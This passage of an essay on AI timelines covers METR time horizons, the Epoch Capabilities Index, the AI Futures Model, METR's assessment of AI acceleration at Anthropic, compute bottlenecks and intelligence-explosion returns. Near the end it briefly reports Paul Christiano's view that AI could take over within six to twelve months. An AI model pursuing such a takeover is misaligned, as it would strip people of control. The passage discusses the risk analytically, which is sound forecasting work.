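The models then began to exceed what the test could reliably measure. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged it from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, which was still few. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released the following month, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that the best models could do most of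 the test, so the 50% point depended on a small number of very long tasks, and METR had more often guessed the human times for those. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May, with a horizon of about 16 hours, it warned that measurements above that level were unreliable.

METR's update of November 20, 2026 is an attempt to fix this. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added more open-ended tasks and tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original test. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites a report by the technology news site The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

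| Models released | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9 times |
| January to August 2025 | 135 days | 6.5 times |
| Recent models, as of November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times |

Human times are harder to measure for the longer tasks, because METR can't easily pay several professionals to spend weeks on the same problem. Faisal reports that most of the human times in the new version are estimates. The test can now distinguish between the strongest models, but it relies more on guesses about how long people would take.

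### Work that needs judgement

METR's older tasks all had results that a program could check. Companies can train models on such tasks through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to success. The test therefore favoured work that developers find easiest to train models to do. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above another Anthropic model, Fable 5.1, but limited that conclusion to verifiable tasks.

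The November update also includes work that is harder to score. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. In another task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

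The models are improving at this kind of work too. METR rated newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". The researchers' verdict is consistent with this only if a design can meet METR's quality standard without being one that METR would use. The update has too few tasks of this kind to estimate a doubling time, and Matt Putz, who co-wrote it, expects trends on them to stay hard to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results.

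This matters for timelines because research, management and policy work all involve deciding what is worth doing. The trend is a good guide to when AGI will arrive if skill at checkable tasks carries over to such decisions after a short delay. Otherwise, AI systems could reach a time horizon of a year on checkable tasks while people still have to choose the projects.

### Working out a date

To estimate when the 50% horizon will reach a working month, or 167 hours (a year of 2,000 working hours divided by 12), a forecaster can multiply the number of doublings needed by the doubling time in months. The number of doublings is log₂(167 / current horizon in hours). It is 2.1 starting from GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a working week (about 40 hours), and 3.4 starting from Claude Mythos Preview's 16 hours in March 2026.

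| Starting point | Horizon | Wait if doubling takes 3.6 months | Wait if doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | about 40 hours | 7 months | 14 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview, central estimate | 16 hours | 12 months | 24 months |
| Same, bottom of 95% interval | 8.5 hours | 15 months | 30 months |
| Same, top of 95% interval | 55 hours | 6 months | 11 months |

Extrapolating the latest horizon from the November update gives a horizon of one working month by about July 2027 at the faster rate and February 2028 at the slower one. Both dates are a little late because GPT-6 Astra came out before the update. The central estimate for Claude Mythos Preview gives March 2027 and March 2028 at the same two rates. For a target this close, the choice of doubling time or starting point can move the date by several months.

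The doubling time matters much more for a distant target. Extending the time horizon from a working month to a working year takes another 3.6 doublings, or 13 months at the faster rate and 25 at the slower one. A forecaster also has to decide what horizon would count as AGI, and METR's data doesn't settle whether that is a month, a year or a whole career.

Requiring more reliability also delays the date. If β is 0.6, the 80% horizon is about a tenth of the 50% horizon, so a system with a 50% horizon of a working month would have an 80% horizon of about two working days. Reaching a month at 80% would take another 3.3 doublings, or about a year at the faster rate. METR has found similar trends at both success rates. It does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

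### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A second trend combines results from many tests. Most AI benchmarks, or standard tests, are useful only for a short time. Weak models all score close to zero, and a few years later strong models all score close to 100%, so the benchmark can't distinguish between models at either end. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) deal with this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* by placing models and benchmarks on a single scale. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the results as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

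The method is related to the one that exam boards use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

and a computer finds the values that best match all the known scores. Take an easy benchmark with a difficulty of 0 and a hard one with a difficulty of 4, both with a slope of 1. The table shows the scores that three invented models would get.

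| Model | Capability | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 1 | 73% | 5% |
| Middle | 3 | 95% | 27% |
| New | 5 | 99% | 73% |

The middle and new models score almost the same on the easy benchmark, but not on the hard one. Even if nobody had tested the old model on the hard benchmark or the new model on the easy one, the middle model's scores on both would still link the old and new models. The index can therefore track progress over many years, even though no single benchmark stays useful for that long.

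The disadvantage of the ECI is that its points have no everyday meaning. METR's horizon is measured in hours, whereas a ten-point rise on the index doesn't directly show what work a model can do. Equal steps on the index correspond to equal changes in the odds of success on a benchmark, but not necessarily to equal gains in usefulness.

The index is still useful for checking whether progress has sped up. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three of the metrics it examined, but these mostly measure programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check and companies have deliberately tried to improve. Epoch AI warns that the speed-up may be less general than the headline suggests. It found no similar speed-up on WeirdML V2, a test that gives models no external tools, though it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

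Estimates of an acceleration also depend on when it is assumed to have begun. In April 2026 Anthropic calculated its own version of the index for its models. Progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9 if the faster period began with Claude Opus 4.5, and by a factor of 4.3 if it began one model later, with Claude Opus 4.6. Few models had come out since then, so a single strong release could greatly change either estimate.

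### Are the doublings equal steps?

On METR's chart, going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks takes up as much space as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both are tenfold increases. METR also assumes that both steps add the same difficulty for AI, since it models difficulty as rising in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption by replacing the straight line with a flexible curve, shared by all 26 AIs in the data, that could bend to fit the results.

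The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. A task that takes a person 30 minutes was therefore not much harder for an AI than one that takes 2 minutes, and the first tenfold increase was much easier than the second. The new curves also predicted results better on tasks that Nguyen and Fithian had left out when fitting them.

GPT-4's horizon of about 4 minutes was inside the flat stretch, so its successors could reach 15 or 20 minutes with only a modest gain in ability. Treating those doublings as equal to later ones overstates how much AI improved in that period. But the flat stretch can't explain the latest doublings, because leading models passed 30 minutes some time ago. The bigger problem for forecasts is that difficulty could level off again or rise more steeply beyond the longest tasks in the data.

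Errors in the human completion times could also distort the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis allowing for uncertainty in those times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons changed a lot. METR leaves out people who failed a task, who would probably have needed longer than those who succeeded. Accounting for their attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

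The doubling time is less affected by errors in METR's times because it depends on ratios between horizons. If the times are all half what they should be, every model's horizon is too, so the line on the logarithmic chart shifts down but keeps its slope. An error by a factor of 2.3 moves the forecast date for a horizon of one working month by 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the faster rate.

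An error that grows with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler gives the example of METR assigning stronger professionals to harder tasks, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are. The true horizon would then be growing faster than METR's figures show. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for the data.

In 2025 Toby Ord suggested that METR's results fit a constant chance of failure for each minute a task would take a human. He later concluded that the chance probably falls as a task goes on, which would mean that an AI that got through the first day of a very long task would be likely to finish it. Zhao shows that the horizon curve cannot support this conclusion, because the same pattern appears when some tasks are harder than others.

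Suppose half of all tasks carry a constant 0.1% chance of failure per minute and the other half a constant 5% chance. The average chance starts at about 2.6% per minute. After an hour, the AI has failed nearly all of the hard tasks, so most of those still running are easy ones and the average has dropped to about 0.3%.

Zhao also ran four experiments on two openly available models to see whether longer tasks make the early steps harder. The models had to carry out a series of steps that a program could check one by one. When Zhao asked for twice as many steps, average accuracy on the same early steps fell every time. Much of the drop came from the longer lists in the prompt. The experiments used an artificial task, but they suggest that success on day-long projects may not carry over to the first day of a month-long one.

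### Benchmark tasks and ordinary work

The largest challenge to the trend comes from evidence of how AI performs on real work. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on the tasks in METR's original test, which are easier and more checkable. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on actual work from Epoch AI. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's own index, met the standard the organisation expects of its employees.

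In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam tried to measure the gap between how AI models perform at work and on METR's test. Naam used figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their internal use of AI to work out how long a task their models could complete with 80% success. Naam then estimated the models' horizons on METR's test from their ECI scores. The estimated METR horizon was 33 times the workplace figure at OpenAI and 41 times at Google.

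Naam also gives much larger ratios, based on the best AI available on September 1, 2026. Its estimated 80% horizon of 26.7 hours is 133 times OpenAI's workplace figure and 177 times Google's, which implies workplace horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. Faisal reports the same figure for Google but an adjusted one of 16 minutes for OpenAI. The ratios of 33 and 41 are fairer because each compares two horizons for the same model. OpenAI's own statement supports the finding that workplace horizons are shorter, but how much shorter is Naam's calculation, which depends on how accurately an ECI score can predict a METR horizon.

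Naam's critics make that point about the ECI, and they also object that some of the tasks employees ask for are impossible, for instance because a file is missing. If 15% of tasks are impossible, the AI has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, which makes its 80% horizon four times shorter with a β of 1 and ten times shorter with a β of 0.6. If more than 20% are impossible, no AI can have an 80% horizon. The 15% is an illustration, but a share of that size could account for much of a 33-fold gap.

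Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies. Outsiders can't easily check this, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR considered the most informative evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Such a gap is also consistent with METR's own account of its measure. METR describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than real work and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by factors of hundreds or thousands. It has found similar exponential trends in other fields, with horizons of different lengths. Naam's figures therefore count more against reading a one-week horizon as the ability to do an employee's job for a week than against the trend itself.

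A forecast depends most on whether the workplace horizon is growing at the same rate as METR's. If it is, a 33-fold gap means a delay of about five doublings, which would take 18 months at the faster rate and three years at the slower one. Naam argues that it isn't, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. Faisal reports that the gap roughly tripled after June. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, METR's horizon would only slightly more than double in four months, so the gap could not have tripled unless workplace performance had fallen. Naam must therefore be comparing OpenAI's figures with a steeper forecast, at least in part.

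Four months is also a short period, and employees may give AI harder work as it improves, which would hide some of the progress. Companies could resolve much of this uncertainty by testing each new model on a fixed set of ordinary work tasks, with the impossible ones removed.

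## Models of AI that speeds up its own research

Extending a trend in AI progress such as METR's assumes that research will continue much as before. But AI already does part of that research. If it speeds up researchers, they will build better systems sooner, and those systems will speed up research further. Some forecasters model this feedback loop to estimate when AI could do all of the research itself.

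### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, published the best-known early model, which did not include AI speeding up its own research. It estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, and when somebody could afford it. Nobody knew how much it would take, so Cotra looked for comparisons in biology. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a person has lived about a billion seconds by their early thirties, which makes about 10²⁴ operations for a lifetime of learning. At the other extreme, Cotra put the computation done by all nervous systems over evolutionary history at about 10⁴¹ operations. Cotra gave most weight to estimates in between, based on how much data it might take to train a neural network roughly as powerful as the brain.

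Cotra then assumed that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years and that better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to a ceiling. Transformative AI becomes affordable once a project can buy the computation needed to train it.

Suppose the gap in 2025 is a factor of about 17 million, or 24 doublings. Cheaper computation closes 0.4 doublings a year, better algorithms another 0.4 and higher spending 0.5, for a total of 1.3. The gap therefore closes after 24/1.3 years, or about 18, in 2043. Repeating the calculation for the whole range of possible requirements gives a probability distribution, and Cotra's had a median near 2050.

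In 2022 Cotra moved the median to about 2040. One reason was that Cotra now required less of the AI, since one that could automate AI research might develop everything else that was needed. Cotra also thought that training might take less computation than many of the anchors implied, and AI had progressed surprisingly fast. The assumed rate of progress in algorithms also looks too slow. Researchers at Epoch AI and elsewhere later estimated that the computation needed to reach a given quality of language model had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, algorithms in the example contribute 1.5 doublings a year instead of 0.4, and the gap closes in 10 years instead of 18.

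### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, released the AI Futures Model, a forecast centred on automated research. The model tracks effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the software. More effective compute makes AI better at writing code and improves its "research taste", meaning its skill at choosing which experiments to run. Better coding lets a company run more experiments, and better taste helps it learn more from each. The results improve the software, which raises effective compute again. This loop is slowed by the scarcity of computing power for experiments and by the increasing difficulty of finding each improvement.

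The model gives dates for several milestones. An Automated Coder is AI good enough at coding that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) is AI good enough at research that the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), the team's definition of AGI, matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

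The team first used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. In August 2026 it made coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers, its preferred measure. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) attributes the change to two problems with time horizons. Nobody knows which time horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would. People also disagree about whether horizons will grow faster than exponentially, and the answer greatly changes the forecast date.

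A simple version of the new method needs only three numbers. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the team assumes that the uplift *minus one* grows exponentially. The wait for an Automated Coder is then

months = D × log₂((U_AC − 1) / (U_now − 1))

where *D* is the doubling time in months, *U_now* is the present uplift and *U_AC* is the uplift an Automated Coder would give. Kokotajlo's central estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a final uplift of 20. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028.

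The present uplift is hard to measure. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. An Anthropic staff survey in April 2026 gave an average of 4. The next table applies the formula to both ends of this range, using both Kokotajlo's doubling time and a faster one of 3.5 months that the team derived from Anthropic's surveys.

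| Coding uplift in August 2026 | Automated Coder if the gain doubles every 5 months | If it doubles every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | April 2030 | March 2029 |
| 2 | May 2028 | November 2027 |
| 4 | September 2027 | May 2027 |

The dates range from 2027 to 2030, mostly because of disagreement about how much AI was already helping. Lifland and colleagues also tried company revenue as a guide and found that all three methods gave similar dates. They took some encouragement from this, though each author still had to decide how to weight the methods.

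### How the team's dates moved

During 2025 the team moved its median dates for AGI about three years later, but it has moved them earlier in every 2026 update. The table gives median dates for an Automated Coder.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Before the April 2026 update | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

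Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) attribute the April change partly to new data in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. METR had released a new version of its test, and recent models had longer time horizons. Kokotajlo shortened the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, but also cut the time horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 was so impressive. With a constant four-month doubling time, that judgement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

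The ranges around the August medians are also wide. Lifland's 10th to 90th percentile range ran from June 2027 to October 2070. These forecasts assume that companies move as fast as technically feasible, so they leave out delays from regulation or a voluntary pause.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Outsiders have had little information about how much AI helps the leading companies. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that this information has come mainly from the companies themselves. On November 5, 2026, METR published an assessment based on eleven weeks of access to Anthropic.

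Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR reached its estimate. Between August 12 and October 29, the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the project. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

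METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

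That interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, it covers only errors in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. Other assumptions about the tests' difficulty gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests.

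METR guessed AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

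Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which Anthropic said could help other developers go faster. METR saw this material, so it had better reasons for its conclusion than the index alone.

An episode from August shows why independent access is still useful. Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's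 July models was low, but suggested that they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### Why doubling progress takes much faster researchers

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains why in three steps.

Progress comes partly from using more training compute and partly from better software. When two quantities multiply, their growth rates add, so

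overall rate of progress = software rate + training compute rate

If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to supply all the extra progress. If software and compute each used to contribute one unit a year, doubling the total from two to four requires three units from software, so it has to improve three times as fast. If software used to contribute two units and compute one, doubling the total from three to six requires five units from software, which is 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2.5 to 3, then widens it to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

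The second step is from software to researchers. People need computing power to test their ideas, so faster thinking alone does not speed up software in proportion. Cotra uses a standard formula from economics, the Cobb-Douglas function, with equal weight on labour and experiment compute:

software rate = labour^0.5 × experiment compute^0.5

If compute for experiments stays on its previous trend, research labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up in software. A two- to threefold speed-up therefore requires AI to have made researchers four to nine times as fast.

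Cotra's last step allows for ideas getting harder to find. A company that progresses twice as fast also uses up the easy improvements twice as fast, so it needs ever more labour to maintain that pace. Cotra thinks that after several months, maintaining it may take about a tenfold speed-up. Such a speed-up would help more than having ten times as many staff, because it is as if each researcher had ten days to work for every calendar day.

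The result depends heavily on the starting figure and on the weight given to labour. The table shows the results of the first two steps using METR's estimate for all developers and different weights for labour. The ranges come from assuming that software previously contributed either two-thirds or half of all progress.

| Increase in overall progress | Weight on labour 0.3 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.7 |
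|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 5–7 times | 2.6–3.2 times | 2.0–2.3 times |
| 2 times | 21–39 times | 6–9 times | 3.7–4.8 times |

Researchers must speed up more than overall progress does in every case, so Cotra's main point holds. The size of their speed-up is much less certain. With a figure of 1.4 and equal weights, it would be about threefold, before subtracting the part of the acceleration unrelated to AI.

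Cotra also compares METR's findings with Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the highest sustained earlier rate and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it might soon meet this threshold, but Cotra thinks it already has.

### A superhuman AI researcher in 2027

The AI Futures Project published a new forecast five days after METR's assessment. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, first estimate how much AI alone has sped up progress. If the overall figure is 1.9 and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, then the figure for AI alone is about 1.7. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 had been less than 4%.

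Kokotajlo and his co-authors now all expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, provided there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. They reached this forecast by comparing several methods. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match METR's findings | February 2027 |
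| Extending the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift for each point on the index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | late 2027 |
| Extending the speed-ups that staff report | mid-2028 |

For the first row, the team ran its existing model with many different settings and kept only the runs in which AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November 2026. This is a reasonable way to use new evidence if the model's structure is sound. But such runs had been very unlikely under the model, so its structure may be wrong, and the remaining runs could match the November figure for the wrong reasons. The team looked for the cause of its error but reached no firm conclusion. When it also required the runs to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later.

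The other rows are not independent confirmations either, because most of them extend measurements from Anthropic. If Anthropic's recent figures are unusual, several of the dates are wrong for the same reason. None of the simple extrapolations from those measurements fully includes the effect of further automation.

The condition that there is no substantial slowdown could also fail. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up. A forecaster who saw a 25% chance of a substantial slowdown, and a 60% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if there were no such slowdown, could put the overall chance of that researcher in 2027 as low as 45%.

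The authors also give TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. This also assumes that an AI which excels at AI research would soon learn to do everything else. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), the economist Karthik Tadepalli objects that METR's assessment contains no evidence on this point. People with long timelines often accept that AI research may soon be automated, but they expect delays afterwards, for instance because AI developers would have to collect data in fields where it is scarce. METR's findings give them little reason to change their minds about these delays.

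Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months and has called for a pause.

### How much staff reports can show

Cotra notes that a tenfold speed-up fits reports from Anthropic staff, who said in October that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. But these reports came from informal Slack polls, in which people voted with emoji, and METR treated them as very loose evidence.

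People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a METR trial in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had actually made them about 20% slower. AI tools have improved enormously since then, but nobody has shown that people have become better at judging how much the tools help. In May 2026 METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a fourfold uplift, taken literally, would mean that AI was as useful to Anthropic as having every technical employee do four hours of work in every hour, including hours spent in meetings. The author thought this very unlikely.

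Counting output avoids the problem of self-assessment but doesn't measure quality. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each produced eight times as much code a day as in earlier years. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that this increase therefore almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

The trend in self-reported uplift is more useful than its level. In Anthropic's surveys, reported coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the reported gain (uplift minus 1) rose from 0.25 to 3. If staff always report three times the true gain, the true gain rose from about 0.08 to 1. Either way, the gain grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. Constant exaggeration therefore doesn't change the doubling time, but growing exaggeration would make it look too short. The level still affects the forecast date, because a smaller gain today has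 further to grow.

METR bases its estimate of overall progress on test scores and internal data, so the estimate would hold even if every staff poll were wrong. Its 80% figure is less certain because METR had to weigh competing explanations that the staff disagreed about.

### Limited compute for experiments

METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, but companies also use compute for smaller experiments. Tadepalli argues that growth in this experiment compute probably drove some of the acceleration. In Cotra's formula, if experiment compute is double what its earlier trend would have produced, the extra labour needed is halved. The estimated speed-up would then fall from between four and nine times to between two and four and a half times, and AI would have contributed less to the acceleration.

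A shortage of experiment compute could also stop the loop later. The Cobb-Douglas formula assumes that more labour always helps, however little computing power is available. In practice, an AI researcher with many ideas may still have to wait for chips to test them. The elasticity of substitution measures how well one input can replace another. It is 1 in the Cobb-Douglas formula and lower when each input depends more on the other. The table shows how much faster software would improve if experiment compute were fixed and both inputs were equally important.

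| Speed-up of research labour | Elasticity 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | Elasticity 0.8 | Elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 2.7 times | 1.8 times |
| 100 times | 10 times | 5.3 times | 2.0 times |
| Unlimited | no limit | 16 times | 2 times |

With an elasticity of 0.5, software could never improve more than twice as fast, which is too slow to double overall progress. Davidson (2026) similarly concludes in *Updates from METR report* that the doubling rules out the strongest views about compute bottlenecks. The doubling doesn't rule out bottlenecks that take effect later. The first two columns differ little at a tenfold speed-up but greatly at a hundredfold one, so today's data can hardly distinguish them.

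If the right figure for overall progress is 1.4, software would have to improve only 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast, which is within the limit even under the strong bottleneck. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is evidence against an early limit, but Anthropic redacted the details.

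### Diminishing returns and the software feedback loop

If AI did nearly all the research and the supply of chips were fixed, better software would let the same chips do more research, which would improve the software again. Forecasters call this a software intelligence explosion if the acceleration sustains itself. That happens only if the gains from better software outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, concluded in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* that the gains probably do, though it considered fixed computing power a major obstacle.

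*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates two kinds of improvement in AI. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much research it produces per unit of computing power on tasks it can already do. An intelligence explosion needs both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improved, people would still have to do the remaining tasks, which would limit the pace of research. If only capability improved, the same chips would have to cover more tasks and would do less of each.

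For both capability and efficiency, Tadepalli calculates a return, *r*, which is the number of times each doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Capability is measured here as the amount of research possible before the human-only tasks hold it back. Progress accelerates only if both returns are above 1. Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, so efficiency is likely to be the limit. The 95% interval for efficiency runs from 0.45 to 2.52. In simulations that draw each input at random from its plausible range, an explosion occurs 49% of the time.

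An explosion in this sense can be slow. When efficiency is the limit, each doubling of total research takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. In the table, the first doubling is assumed to take a year.

| Return on efficiency | Change in time for each further doubling | Time for five doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 (bottom of interval) | 46% longer | 148 months |
| 1.07 (central estimate) | 5% shorter | 55 months |
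| 2.52 (top of interval) | 65% shorter | 18 months |

At the central estimate, progress accelerates without limit in principle, but five doublings take only five months less than they would at a steady pace. The 49% is therefore not the chance of superintelligence within months of automating research. A sudden explosion needs a return well above 1. Tadepalli finds that existing estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten. Measuring efficiency progress better would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs at all. The calculation also leaves out limits on compute for experiments and training, which could prevent an explosion even when both returns are high.

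METR's findings are stronger evidence about when AI research will be automated than about what will happen afterwards. Davidson's views shifted a lot towards earlier automation but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion. The recent improvement in AI produced far more research labour than Davidson had expected, which strengthens one part of the feedback loop. It provides less evidence about how much progress the next doubling of research effort will bring.

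### One company and one year

The forecast for 2027 relies on about a year of faster progress at Anthropic. In that year the company released Claude Mythos Preview, which scored well above the trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that this model may belong to a new, larger tier and have taken more compute than usual to train. Anthropic may also optimise more heavily for its own internal tests. Either would raise scores without making Anthropic's researchers faster.

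Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that scores from public models alone could fit a single jump followed by a return to the old rate of progress, but that scores from unreleased models do not. METR had more data than earlier estimates used, and its result was well above what some informed people had predicted. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

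The recent gains could also combine a jump with a smaller acceleration. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), posted on LessWrong, redraws METR's chart without the smaller Sonnet models. The data fit a jump at Mythos Preview followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. METR's steeper trend is about 29 points a year on the index, which implies about 15 a year before. If 10 of the latest 29 points came from a one-off increase in model size, the underlying rate would be 19 points a year, or 1.25 times the old one. Anthropic would then gain about 19 points in the following year instead of 29 or more, and the case for a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would be much weaker.

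## How long new capability takes to change the economy

A company could have a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 while most hospitals, offices and factories kept working much as they do today. Many people with long timelines accept that AI is improving quickly but expect the rest of society to take far longer to change.

### From invention to reorganisation

A new technology usually passes through four overlapping stages before it transforms an economy. The table illustrates them with an invented example, an AI that can assess insurance claims.

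| Stage | What happens | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | A developer's model assesses test claims as well as an expert | Research, data and computing power |
| Product | A software firm connects the model to insurers' records and makes it reliable enough to sell | Rare but costly errors, security, legal liability |
| Adoption | Insurers buy the product and their staff use it | Regulators' approval, long contracts, training, distrust |
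| Reorganisation | Insurers redesign jobs and departments around it | Habit, shortages of new skills, opposition from staff |

Reorganisation can take the longest. Sarma and colleagues cite research on American manufacturing, where productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Many owners began by replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor that drove the same shafts and belts. They gained much more once they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor.

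AI may spread faster because companies can deliver it over the internet. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. But signing up for a chatbot is a much smaller step than rebuilding a business around one, so this figure is weak evidence of how quickly businesses will do that.

### AI as a normal technology

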